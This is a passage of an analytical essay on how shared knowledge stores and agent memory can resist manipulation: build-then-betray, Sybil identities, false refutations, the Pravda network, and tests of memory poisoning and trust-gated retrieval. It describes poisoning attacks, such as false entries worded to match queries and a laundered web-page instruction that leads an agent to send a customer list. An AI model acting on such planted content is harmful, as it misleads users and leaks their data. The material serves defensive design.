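### Earning a record in order to spend it

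In build-then-betray, a source makes true claims until readers trust it and then uses that trust to pass off false ones. The attack on XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux, followed this pattern over more than two years. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to Lasse Collin, the volunteer who maintained the program. Other accounts, which nobody has linked to real people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a second maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a back door that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it a month later while investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached some test releases of Linux but few systems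 in everyday use.

A higher penalty ratio would not have stopped this attack, because no one had refuted any of Jia Tan's work before the back door appeared. A reputation score can limit repeated lies, but here a single betrayal would have been enough to cause harm. Freund found the back door by examining the software's behaviour, not Jia Tan's record. Some entries in a knowledge store, such as advice to install a particular package, carry a similar risk because many agents may act on them before anyone notices a fault.

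A strategy that takes less effort is to build trust with easy claims, such as release dates, and then lie about a security flaw. Scoring each subject separately, or giving less credit for trivial claims, makes this harder. On a wiki, one person can also use one account to damage a page and another to repair it. The second account gets credit because the repair is a good edit, even though the page ends up as it was before the damage.

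A buyer can acquire a trusted name instead of earning trust. Prost points out that reputation becomes a tradeable asset once names can change hands. The Hairpin, a women's website that closed in 2018, later came back under a new owner who filled it with AI-generated articles, *Wired* reported in 2024. A store that scored the site by its address would have credited the new articles with the old writers' record. According to economic work by Steven Tadelis, trade in names does give an owner who hopes to sell a reason to keep the name's record clean until the sale. This incentive doesn't apply to a buyer who plans to use up the name's reputation.

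### How good conduct delays detection

*SuperLocalMemory*, a 2026 preprint by the developer of the memory system it describes, includes a small test of build-then-betray. The developer simulated three scenarios with ten agents each and 200 operations per agent. The developer calls all three scenarios adversarial, but in one every agent was honest. Trust was a beta score with starting counts of 2 and 1, so each agent began at 0.667.

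In another scenario, one of the ten agents was malicious throughout. It finished with a score of 0.048, while the honest agents finished at 0.946, the gap of 0.90 that the preprint highlights. In the remaining scenario, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began writing content that contradicted the store. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249.

These results depend on how well the simulation recognised bad conduct, and the preprint doesn't explain how the signals were generated. The honest agents' scores are consistent with a run in which none of their operations counted against them. By the beta formula, a score of 0.946 corresponds to about 15 units of good evidence and no bad evidence.

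A real monitor would make mistakes. One of the system's negative signals is a write that contradicts existing entries. An honest agent that reported a new head of an agency would trigger it, while a lie on a subject the store had never covered would not. If the monitor also misjudged 5% of honest operations and gave each the weight that the treacherous agent's bad writes seem to have had, honest agents would finish with a score of about 0.82. The preprint also describes a different scoring rule from the one tested, in which agents start at 1.0 and move by small steps that shrink as signals accumulate, so the test provides little evidence about that rule.

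The same figures show how much time a good record buys before a score falls below 0.3 and the system blocks the agent. If a is the agent's good evidence, including the starting count of 2, the block requires this much bad evidence:

bad evidence needed = 2.33a − 1

A new agent has an a of 2, so about 3.7 units of bad evidence are enough to block it. After 100 good operations, a is about 9.2, and blocking the agent takes 20.5 units, or 5.6 times as many. If the bad evidence accumulated evenly, the treacherous agent completed about 77 of its 100 bad writes before its score crossed the blocking threshold. An agent that wrote false content at the same rate from the start would have completed about 14, and one that began after 200 good operations would have completed about 140. A forgetting factor would limit how much a good record delays the block.

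A blocked agent that returned under a new identity would start at 0.667 again and could make another 14 bad writes. New identities are harder to get in this system than in an open store, because it runs on one user's computer and the user has to connect each agent.

### Starting again under a new name

Harsher penalties make a new identity more attractive, as the earlier comparison of loss rates showed. With a starting score of 0.5, a threshold of 0.7 and a gain rate of 10%, a source with a new name needs five confirmed claims before the store accepts what it says. The table shows what a source would save by changing its name just after two lies have lowered its score from near 1.

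| Share of the score lost per lie | Score after two lies | Confirmed claims needed under the old name | Claims saved by a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 12 | 7 |

Beyond a certain point, raising the penalty for refuted claims affects only the sources that keep their names. A liar who can change names freely never has to earn back more than five claims, however harsh the penalty is, while an honest source that keeps its name after two mistaken refutations has to earn back 12 at the highest loss rate.

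A lower starting score deters name changes but also slows honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that a community can't avoid a drawback of this kind when names are free. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they gain 1 point each, and if both cheat, they gain nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 points and the other member loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but members can take a new name at any time. Members occasionally make mistakes, and newcomers replace a fixed share of the members each round.

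If names are permanent, members can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. A member who can easily change names can cheat, then return and be welcomed as a newcomer. Cooperation survives if established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it to gain a good record. These "dues" make an established name worth keeping. Genuine newcomers are cheated too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

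It might seem better to welcome newcomers until somebody cheats, and to distrust them only in the next round. But in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so the distrust would be nearly constant. Friedman and Resnick show that, when mistakes are rare, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than this one:

average payoff per round = 1 − α / (2 − α)

If 10% of members leave each round (α = 0.1), the average payoff is about 0.95 instead of 1, so each member loses about half a point over an average stay of ten rounds. The exact loss depends on the model's payoffs, but the reason for it also applies to a knowledge store. Nobody has a reason to protect a clean record if a new name is just as good.

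A store can place a burden on newcomers by giving their claims extra review or a low weight. Friedman and Resnick found that less is wasted when the burden on newcomers benefits established members than when newcomers go through a probation with little at stake. A store could therefore ask newcomers to test some of its existing entries, which would be useful even if they later left.

An entry fee is a more open form of dues, but it works badly when members differ in wealth. Suppose money matters 100 times as much to poor members as to rich ones. In the model, cheating once gains 1 point, so a fee that deters the rich from cheating and rejoining is worth 100 points to a poor member. If 10% of members leave each round, a whole stay is worth only about 10 points, so the poor would never join. Similarly, a fee large enough to deter a government's propaganda service would keep out hobbyists.

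Friedman and Resnick's solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier". An intermediary checks who each person is and certifies one pseudonym per person in each community. Encryption prevents the intermediary from seeing which pseudonym it has certified. People can't shed the record attached to this identifier, so others don't need to distrust newcomers who use one. One person can run thousands of AI agents, so a store would have to issue the identifiers to the agents' owners.

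### One party with many names

Someone who can easily get new names can also use them all at once. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked whether members of a network could establish that two names belong to different parties without an authority such as Friedman and Resnick's intermediary.

The only direct test of whether names belong to different parties is to set a task that one party could not complete alone, such as solving a separate hard puzzle for each name within a short time. A party with 20 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as 20 members. If the tests take place at different times, one party can pass them all with the same computer and collect any number of names.

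Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers has a similar weakness. If three vouchers are enough, a party that already has three accepted names can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that a network without a central authority can exclude Sybil identities only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all names at the same time, and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of faulty or dishonest parties. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

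A central authority can in principle prevent Sybil attacks by giving each party only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person check. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. A company with a staff directory already does most of this, but a store that draws on the open web can't.

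Limits on each identity do little to stop someone who has many identities. If each name can confirm ten entries a day, 50 names can confirm 500. Prost suggests basing such limits on how fast people read. Someone who judges a 7,000-word paper five minutes after opening it can't have read it all, since that would take about half an hour. This check won't work for AI agents, which can read the paper in seconds. A store could instead require agents to submit the output of any test they claim to have run, and repeat a sample of the tests to discourage them from inventing results.

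Penalties are also harder to design when one party has several names. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2026), Chitra, Penna and Schneider studied blockchain networks where operators can lose a deposit for misconduct. An operator can attack under some of its names while keeping others out of it, or attack under several names together. They proved that no rule for taking deposits prevents both kinds of attack. Their theorem doesn't cover knowledge stores, but these face a similar difficulty. A party can tell all its lies under one disposable name to protect its others. Or, if a store bans a name after three lies, the party can spread 20 lies across ten names without losing any of them.

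*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do, and the loss to each honest user doesn't grow with the size of the community. But because the limit applies per user, it constrains an attacker much less if they can create many accounts.

### Mutual endorsement

Many reputation systems, such as EigenTrust, calculate scores from a network of endorsements. Such a system is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements, so that swapping two members' names would just swap their scores. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric system can resist Sybil identities, except one that gives everyone the same score.

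In their proof, an attacker creates a fake copy of the entire network, including who endorses whom. Because the system ignores names, it cannot distinguish the copy from the original. The attacker therefore controls a fake version of the most trusted member that has the same score as the real one.

In the earlier EigenTrust example, agent A had a standing of 0.45 and agent D had 0.09. Suppose D creates fake versions of all four agents, with the same endorsements among them. If the calculation starts with equal standings for all eight, the real and fake networks each end up with half the total. The fake A has a standing of 0.23, the same as the real A, and D and its four fakes together hold 0.55.

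The proof doesn't apply to systems that treat particular members as special. The full version of EigenTrust starts from members chosen in advance as trustworthy, so a fake network that none of them endorses, directly or indirectly, gains no trust. The choice of these members matters a great deal, because anyone who deceives one of them can pass trust on to fakes.

Cheng and Friedman showed that some systems of this kind resist Sybil identities, in the sense that no fake can outrank its creator. One is maximum flow, which treats trust like water running through pipes from the reader to each source. The narrowest pipe on a path limits how much can arrive. If a reader gives agent J 3 units of trust based on past experience, J can endorse ten fakes with 1,000 units each, but none will score more than 3.

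J still has 11 names with 3 units each, for a total of 33. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed a stricter standard in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, based on an attacker's combined score. A system fails if attackers can add names to increase that score without limit, relative to what they earned through honest work. Maximum flow fails this test, and a knowledge store that added up the scores of everyone who supported a claim would have the same weakness. It could instead calculate a single flow from the reader to all the supporters together, which would limit J and the ten fakes to 3 units in total.

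People can also use mutual endorsement to gain undeserved trust in systems that don't calculate reputation scores. Between 2012 and 2022, an editor known as Zhemao wrote more than 200 linked articles about medieval Russia for the Chinese Wikipedia and filled them with invented people, battles and places. She claimed to have a doctorate in history from a Moscow university and used at least four other accounts to support her. Other editors trusted her, and some praised her work. In 2022 a novelist called Yifan became curious about a silver mine described in the articles. With the help of Russian speakers, he found that some of the references were to pages or editions that did not exist. Zhemao apologised and admitted that she did not have a doctorate.

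The articles supported one another because one person had written them all, so a check for contradictions between them would have found little. Honest editors added to her reputation by praising the articles, but they had judged them by their detail and footnotes. Yifan discovered the hoax by comparing the articles with the sources they cited.

### False refutation of rivals

A source can also gain an advantage by discrediting its rivals. In cq, three false flags would cut a unit's confidence from 0.9 to 0.45, halving its ranking score and possibly letting a competing unit take its place in the results.

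Asymmetric updating makes this attack easier. At a loss rate of 30%, one false refutation takes any rival's score below a threshold of 0.7. At a loss rate of 10%, it takes three false refutations to bring a rival's score from 0.95 to below that threshold.

A store can deter false refutations by making critics risk something. Stack Overflow deducts one reputation point from users who vote an answer down, and Prost argues that unfounded criticism should carry a larger penalty than unfounded praise. But such penalties can also discourage honest critics, who may already fear retaliation from those they criticise. Knowledge stores have an advantage over Prost's scientific network because many of their claims are easy to test. A critic of the GitHub entry could attach the request it sent and the code it received, and another agent could repeat the request before the store changed anyone's score.

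Someone with many identities can combine these strategies, using the identities to confirm their own claims, endorse one another and refute rivals. To counter this, Prost ranks each account by its weakest signal, so that raising only one signal gains nothing. In his simulations on synthetic data, networks of fake identities lost rank once they grew beyond a small size, but honest accounts' ranks reflected the quality of their work less closely. Prost also proved, in a simplified model, that the method fails if some combination of actions raises every signal by more than it costs.

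### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites in dozens of languages that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites attracted few human readers, the project suggested that their purpose might be to influence language models, a practice it called "LLM grooming". A system that measures corroboration by counting websites would treat one article repeated across the network as widespread agreement.

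Researchers disagree about whether this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers. In August 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found that only 5% of answers repeated false claims. About 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to debunk them, and mostly in response to questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They concluded that the chatbots had found the network's pages because there was little else to find, which is called a data void.

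The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had promoted, and some of its prompts assumed that a claim was true or asked for help spreading it. Its figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would receive Russian propaganda. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so neither shows how often current chatbots repeat the network's claims.

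The two explanations call for different defences. If chatbots repeat a claim because it appears on 150 websites, a store can recognise the copies and count them as one report. But if they repeat it because they find nothing else, removing 149 of the copies would make no difference. When a claim has only one origin and no reliable source has examined it, the store can mark it as unconfirmed, since a lack of contradiction may only mean that nobody else has looked. Both explanations may be partly right, because a network that publishes millions of articles is more likely to have one on any obscure subject.

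## How should the signals be combined when the store is read?

A query to a knowledge store may match hundreds of entries, but the reading agent usually receives only the top five or fifteen. The store therefore has to weigh each entry's relevance against the trust its source deserves. Suppose an entry from an unknown website has a relevance of 0.9 and a trust score of 0.3, while an entry based on a developer's test has a relevance of 0.4 and a trust score of 0.7. The table shows how four designs would treat the website's entry.

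| Design | Treatment of the website's entry |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | With equal weights it scores 0.60 and beats the developer's 0.55, because high relevance makes up for low trust |
| Minimum | It scores 0.3, its lower signal, and loses to the developer's 0.4 |
| Gate | The store removes it if entries need a trust score of at least 0.5 |
| Cap | It competes on relevance alone, but only for the few places open to untrusted entries |

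### A test with plain false statements

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a weighted sum in Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. The questions came from LongMemEval, a standard test whose answers are in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote a plausible false answer and three short exchanges that stated it in the question's own words. For instance, if the user had 20 Spotify playlists, the exchanges gave the number as 15. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory and contained no hidden instructions. For each question, Aegis passed the 15 highest-ranked entries to another model, which wrote the answer.

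With no trust weighting, the false entries cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. One of them ranked first for every question, and on average they took three of the 15 places. The model usually received the correct evidence as well (for 99% of questions in a closely related run), so it often answered wrongly despite having that evidence. The test can't show whether accuracy fell more because of the false entries' high rank or because of their repetition.

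Aegis also screens entries before saving them. It checks their format, looks for passwords and personal data, searches for known patterns of hostile instructions, and can use a language model to judge them. In a separate test, this screening caught 83% of malicious instructions hidden in tool output and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. The screening rejected none of the 360 false exchanges. As with the GitHub claim, nothing in the text showed that the playlist count was false.

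### Why the default trust weight failed

Leaving out some smaller terms, Aegis ranked entries by this score:

score = 0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust

Similarity measures how close an entry's meaning is to the question's, and is near 1 for a close match. Trust depends on the channel the entry came through, and is 0 for web pages, tool output and other agents' writing, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. Trust has a weight of 0.15, so a trusted entry gets a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7, or 0.105. Similarity has a weight of 0.60, so an untrusted entry can cancel this bonus if its similarity is higher by 0.105 / 0.60, or 0.175.

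The false entries scored 0.32 higher on similarity than the genuine evidence because they copied the question's wording. This gave them a 0.192-point advantage, almost twice the bonus. Accuracy with the default weight was 0.317, statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with no defence.

Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. The bonus became 0.245, and an untrusted entry needed 0.544 more similarity to overcome it. Accuracy rose to 0.475, and a false entry ranked first for only 2% of the questions.

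### The cost of excluding untrusted sources

In that test, every untrusted entry was false. Karunanidhi therefore ran two more tests, one in which about 94% of the untrusted entries were harmless and one in which the evidence needed to answer the questions was untrusted.

| Untrusted entries | Accuracy without trust weighting | Accuracy with the larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| False statements only | 0.300 | 0.475 |
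| False statements and many harmless entries | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| The needed evidence, with no false statements | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

Karunanidhi acknowledges that the 0.7000 result looks better than it should. None of the harmless entries held evidence, so excluding them lost no evidence and removed distractions. When the evidence was untrusted, none of it reached the model, and 96% of the time the model's answer was that the memory didn't contain the information.

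This collapse occurred because the larger weight can rank a moderately similar trusted entry above a perfectly similar untrusted one. A trusted entry with a similarity of 0.46 scores 0.452, while an untrusted entry with a perfect similarity of 1 scores 0.450. Each question had a history of about 250 exchanges, which evidently included enough moderately relevant trusted ones to fill all 15 places.

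The penalty also seems to have affected honest entries most. In the original test, false statements still filled 8.8% of the places under the larger weight, or about 1.3 per question, because they closely matched the questions. Untrusted genuine evidence filled none, since nobody had worded it to match.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in such a sum can resist these attacks without excluding honest evidence from untrusted sources. But the tests covered only two weights in one memory system, so a weight between them might preserve some of that evidence. The attacks were also simple, and an attacker who refined the wording against the search system would probably do better.

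Whether the larger weight is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 10% of questions depend on untrusted evidence and that the larger weight doesn't lower accuracy on the rest. Based on the measured figures, it would lower accuracy on unattacked questions from 0.85 to about 0.77 and raise accuracy on attacked ones from 0.30 to about 0.43, so it would improve overall accuracy only if attackers target more than about 38% of questions. This calculation counts "I don't know" as no better than a false answer. For a reader who can look elsewhere after an "I don't know", the larger weight would be worthwhile at a lower attack rate.

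### Multiplying relevance by reliability

Some systems multiply the signals instead of adding them, as cq does with relevance and confidence. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a multiplied score on 120 health documents. They set a reliability for each type of source by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research down to 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Ten of the documents made false or misleading medical claims, and all ten were labelled as either users' posts or AI-generated text.

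Over ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of false documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 of the 50 places to 14. The number of false documents fell for four queries, stayed the same for four, and rose from one to two for a query on cancer screening and another on treatment efficacy.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that the reranking sometimes pushed down harmless documents with low reliability and let false ones take their places. For example, a false user post with a relevance of 0.6 scores 0.24, which beats the 0.21 of an accurate AI-generated page with a relevance of 0.7. With only ten queries, they did no significance test. They also warn that an attacker could label a false document as coming from a reliable source.

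Multiplying the signals can also exclude a source almost completely. With these values, a peer-reviewed paper with a relevance of 0.3 scores 0.285 and outranks an AI-generated page with a relevance of 0.9, which scores 0.27. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared by several agents, multiplies similarity by trust after removing entries that the agent has no permission to read. This is meant to demote weak evidence without discarding it, but the system returns only five entries, so a demoted entry is left out whenever five others score higher.

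### A cap on untrusted results

Karunanidhi proposed instead to cap the share of results that untrusted entries can take, but had not built or tested this. Within the cap, untrusted entries would be ranked by relevance without a penalty, so a moderately relevant trusted entry could no longer displace an untrusted one that holds the only evidence.

The attack used exactly three false entries per question, so a cap of three untrusted entries among the 15 places would not have weakened it. A cap of one would have let through only one false statement, which might be less persuasive than three.

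A tight cap can also exclude useful evidence. When the evidence was untrusted and there was no trust weighting, untrusted entries took between seven and eight places, about half the total. A cap of one would remove most of these entries, which could hurt answers to questions that combine facts from several conversations. If false entries and genuine evidence are both untrusted, they compete for the same place, and a false entry will probably win if it copies the question's wording. The cap therefore protects untrusted evidence from trusted competitors but not from an attacker. Ranking untrusted entries by their sources' own records, or allowing each copy chain only one place, would give the genuine evidence a better chance.

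### Taking the minimum

Prost ranks each account by its weakest signal because manipulation often raises some signals while lowering others. Suppose an account scores 0.5 on each of four signals, and its owner creates a network of fake accounts to endorse it. Three signals rise to 0.9. The fourth, which measures the standing of the endorsers, falls to 0.1 because the fake accounts have none. The account's average rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but its minimum falls to 0.1.

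An average can also resist manipulation if the designer gives enough weight to the signals that manipulation lowers. That requires knowing how each kind of manipulation affects each signal. The minimum works without this knowledge, but it does need signals that an attacker can't inflate together. On X, for example, users compare the likes on a reply with those on the original post, but fake likes distort this comparison as easily as they distort the like count. A store would have the same weakness if it took the minimum of an entry's confirmations and a reputation built from confirmations.

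Prost compared several rules in simulations of scientific publishing. The table shows how 400 fake endorsements changed the percentile rank of a newcomer with one strong paper, and how closely honest accounts' ranks followed the quality of their work, where 1 is a perfect match. The geometric mean multiplies the signals together and takes a root of the product.

| Rule | Newcomer's change in rank | Correlation with quality, honest accounts |
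|---|---|---|
| Average | +42 points | 0.62 |
| Geometric mean | −16 points | 0.57 |
| Minimum | −62 points | 0.51 |

The minimum is less accurate for honest accounts because it ignores everything except the weakest signal. An honest source that scores 0.9 on three signals and 0.3 on the fourth has an average of 0.75, but its minimum puts it below a mediocre source that scores 0.5 on all four. Prost softened this effect by letting signals of misconduct count only when they were extremely bad. Even so, about 7% of honest accounts lost rank because of such a signal, and half of those lost 37 points or more. Honest accounts with unusual habits, such as fast reading, were nearly three times as likely as others to lose enough rank to need human review.

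Taking the minimum of the signals also makes it hard to rank a source that has no score on some of them. In an early version of Prost's design, an inactive newcomer ranked at the 89th percentile and an established, strong researcher at the 75th. The design had filled in the newcomer's missing signals with moderately low values, but an active account with many noisy signals usually had at least one below those values, and so a lower minimum. A store that gave unchecked entries a default score could rank them above checked entries for the same reason.

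All of these results come from synthetic data. Prost doesn't claim that the minimum is better than the geometric mean, which also lowered the rank of every attack in this comparison and treated honest accounts more accurately.

Averaging the signals or taking their minimum is a poor way to decide which of two conflicting claims is true. In the earlier example, three reports from a year ago named Ana Ruiz as head of an agency, and one new report named Tom Beck. Suppose the store scores each claim on its sources' reputation (0.9 for both), the share of sources that support it, and the chance that it is still current.

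| Claim | Reputation | Support | Freshness | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Beck | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Both rules select Ruiz, although Bayes' rule gave an 88% chance that Ruiz had left. This is a mistake because they treat having three old reports as an advantage in itself. A store should therefore use reputation, corroboration and freshness to calculate one probability for the claim, and use a gate or a cap to control what readers may do with the claim.

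### Gates and laundering

A gate can only be as reliable as the score or label it checks. Sunil and colleagues tested the same gate on an agent's memory with two language models scoring the entries. With GPT-4o-mini, the gate rejected all 23 entries that reached it, including harmless ones, and the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it let in the 54 malicious entries mentioned earlier and 28 harmless ones.

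Labels based on an entry's channel avoid this problem, but attackers can get around them by laundering, which hides an entry's untrusted origin. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to do this. An agent may summarise a hostile web page, and the summary then looks like the agent's own note. A trusted tool may repeat text that an attacker gave it. Or the attacker may plant several untrusted entries that agree, which then look like corroboration.

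In one of Louck's examples, a web page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever somebody mentions backups. An agent rewrites the page as a note. Weeks later a user asks about backups, and the agent finds the note and sends the list.

Louck's design records the channel each entry came through when the agent saves it, and anything derived from the entry inherits the entry's trust level. A summary of an untrusted page is untrusted, however harmless it sounds, and the output of a trusted tool is untrusted if the tool received untrusted input. A gate then checks consequential actions, such as payments, setting changes and data transfers. If an untrusted entry supplied the key detail, such as the payee, the action can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted parties confirm that detail or the user approves the action. The approval is valid once, for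 that payee and amount.

Suppose an email gives a new account number for a supplier. The agent may pay into the account if the company's supplier register and the bank both confirm the number. Ten more emails with the same number would make no difference.

### How well the origin gate worked

In a preprint, Louck tested this gate against four alternatives, using eight language models from 2025 or earlier. The table shows how often the agents carried out harmful actions, and how often they carried out legitimate actions that relied on an untrusted source and that nobody had confirmed.

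| Defence | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks | Legitimate but unconfirmed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging the entry's content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracking what each entry derives from | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Controls that assume the memory is clean | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin gate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five setups allowed every legitimate action that trusted parties had confirmed. For the unconfirmed ones, the origin gate asks the user.

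Louck wrote simplified versions of the rival defences, so their failures partly reflect those simplifications. The tracking defence, for instance, treated an entry as trusted when it couldn't establish the entry's origin. The gate's 0% follows almost directly from its rule, which blocks any unconfirmed action that depends on an untrusted entry, so the test mainly shows that the program applied the rule correctly across different models.

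In another of Louck's experiments, a language model rated how malicious each entry looked, and Louck varied the rating at which the system blocked it. Stopping every laundered attack meant blocking every legitimate action. The strictest setting that allowed all the legitimate actions let through 26% of the attacks. Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem because a laundered entry and an honest one can look the same.

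Without the confirmation rule, the gate still stopped every attack, but agents completed 77% of tasks, down from 96%, because they could no longer act on legitimate outside information.

### What the origin gate leaves open

The guarantee assumes that the system labels every origin correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, its false output still carries a trusted label. Louck tested attacks in which hijacked parties confirmed a false detail from an untrusted entry. One hijacked party was never enough, while two independent ones succeeded 67% of the time. Two that shared a data source also succeeded 67% of the time if the gate counted them separately, but never if it counted them as one. Under the published rule, however, the gate requires confirmation only for details from untrusted entries. A hijacked trusted tool that supplied a false payee directly would therefore need no confirmation,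 and Louck names a fully compromised tool as the main remaining risk.

It is also unclear how often two independent trusted parties will be available. When they aren't, the user has to approve the action, and a user who receives many approval requests may stop reading them.

The gate also doesn't prevent biased answers, because an agent may still use an untrusted entry in an answer as long as it shows where the entry came from. In Karunanidhi's test, the gate would have let the agent report 15 playlists, because answering a question isn't a consequential action. Agents use much of what they take from a knowledge store for answers or further writing, so most readers would still need a ranking method or a cap. A cap needs labels that remain after summarising, or an attacker could avoid it by having an agent rewrite a false web page as its own note.

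The guarantee also does not cover memory shared between agents, although sharing is the main purpose of many knowledge stores. If an agent summarises a web page and sends the summary to a common store, the store can verify only that a known agent wrote it. The summary keeps the page's trust level only if the agent passes the label on correctly, so the store relies on every contributing agent to label its entries correctly.

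Inherited labels can also spread too far. Suppose 5% of a wiki's sources are untrusted and a typical page draws on 20 sources. If one untrusted source makes the whole page untrusted, about 64% of pages will be labelled untrusted (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the label will no longer help readers choose between them. Labelling each claim separately keeps the untrusted share near 5%, but the writer then has to record which source each sentence came from.

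## Is it better to judge each claim than to score its source?

A store could do without source scores if it could judge each claim on its own evidence, and Mozilla.ai intends cq to work roughly this way. According to *Architecture*, "Reputation does not reduce scrutiny", so a contributor with hundreds of confirmed units gets the same review as a newcomer. The design still records who contributed each unit. If one unit proved malicious, a reviewer could find the same person's other units without needing a score.

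### The case against scores

A source's score averages over many claims, but a reader usually wants to know whether one particular claim is true. Jia Tan had an excellent record of contributions to XZ Utils until the release with the back door. An honest source can also be right about most things but wrong every time about one, such as a setting it has misunderstood.

The average also doesn't show why a source received its score. A source with a score of 0.7 may make mistakes at random, or be accurate about commands but unreliable about faults, or report accurately but late. A reader should treat each of these differently but can't tell them apart from the score. The score is also hard to contest, because it doesn't give a website's owner a specific complaint to answer, such as that the site reprints press releases.

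Scores also favour established sources. If the counts of confirmed and refuted claims both start at 1, a source with 98 confirmed claims and none refuted scores 0.99, while an equally careful newcomer with one confirmed claim scores 0.67. If the store ranks entries by score, readers mostly see and confirm the older source's entries, so the newcomer catches up slowly. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges a related bias towards agents with more computing power, and identifies no cure for it. These agents can take part more often, and so gain more reputation and influence.

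And once a score affects how a store treats a source, people have a reason to inflate it, buy it or damage a rival's.

### Spending a limited number of checks

The main argument for scoring sources is that a store can't check every claim. Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) point out in *MEDIAREF* that verifying a single claim can take a journalist a full day. Wilson asks whether human review of cq could keep up with millions of contributions. Many false claims look just like true ones, so a quick read won't catch them. The screening in Aegis, for instance, rejected none of 360 plausible false exchanges.

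Suppose a store receives 1,000 claims and can check only 100. One source supplies 800 claims, of which 16 (2%) are false. A weaker source supplies the other 200, of which 40 (20%) are false. Checking a false claim always reveals the error.

| Use of the 100 checks | False claims found, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 5.6 |
| All on the weaker source | 20 |
| 80 on the weaker source, 20 on the stronger | 16.4 |

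Knowing which source is weaker more than triples the number of false claims found. The checks in the last row find 3.6 fewer false claims, but they let the store notice if the stronger source becomes less reliable. If that source's error rate rose from 2% to 20%, it would add 144 false claims per 1,000, and a store that never checked it wouldn't notice. With 20 checks of that source, the store would have a 93% chance of finding at least two errors, compared with 6% if the error rate were still 2%.

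For this purpose, the scores only need to put the sources in the right order, and estimating that order takes few checks. The first hundred random checks would on average refute 1.6 of 80 claims from the stronger source and 4 of 20 from the weaker one, which is already a strong hint. The benefit depends on how much the sources differ and how much harm their errors do. If both erred in 5.6% of their claims, every row of the table would show 5.6. If a false claim from the stronger source did more than ten times as much harm as one from the weaker source, it would be better to use the checks on the stronger source.

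A store that followed cq's policy of equal review would have to either check a random tenth of the claims or skim them all.

Even the most productive plan leaves 36 false claims in the store, so readers still need to know how far to trust the unchecked claims. A source's score can inform that judgement, but its accuracy then matters and the objections above apply in full. The objections are weaker when the store uses the score only to choose what to check, because a good record can then make a check of a false claim less likely but can't change the result.

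### A simulation of weighted votes

*Deliberative Curation*, a preprint, tests its author's own protocol in a simulation where 100 agents vote on whether to accept new entries. Each run has 1,000 entries, half of them good, and each entry gets five reviewers. In the milder scenario, 40% of the agents vote honestly. The others include agents that approve everything, agents that copy the voter with the highest reputation, faulty agents, and agents that try to manipulate the outcome. In the stress scenario, 25% are honest. The table shows precision, the share of accepted entries that were good.

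| Method | Milder scenario | Stress scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Full protocol without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Full protocol with votes visible | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| One agent with a high reputation decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |

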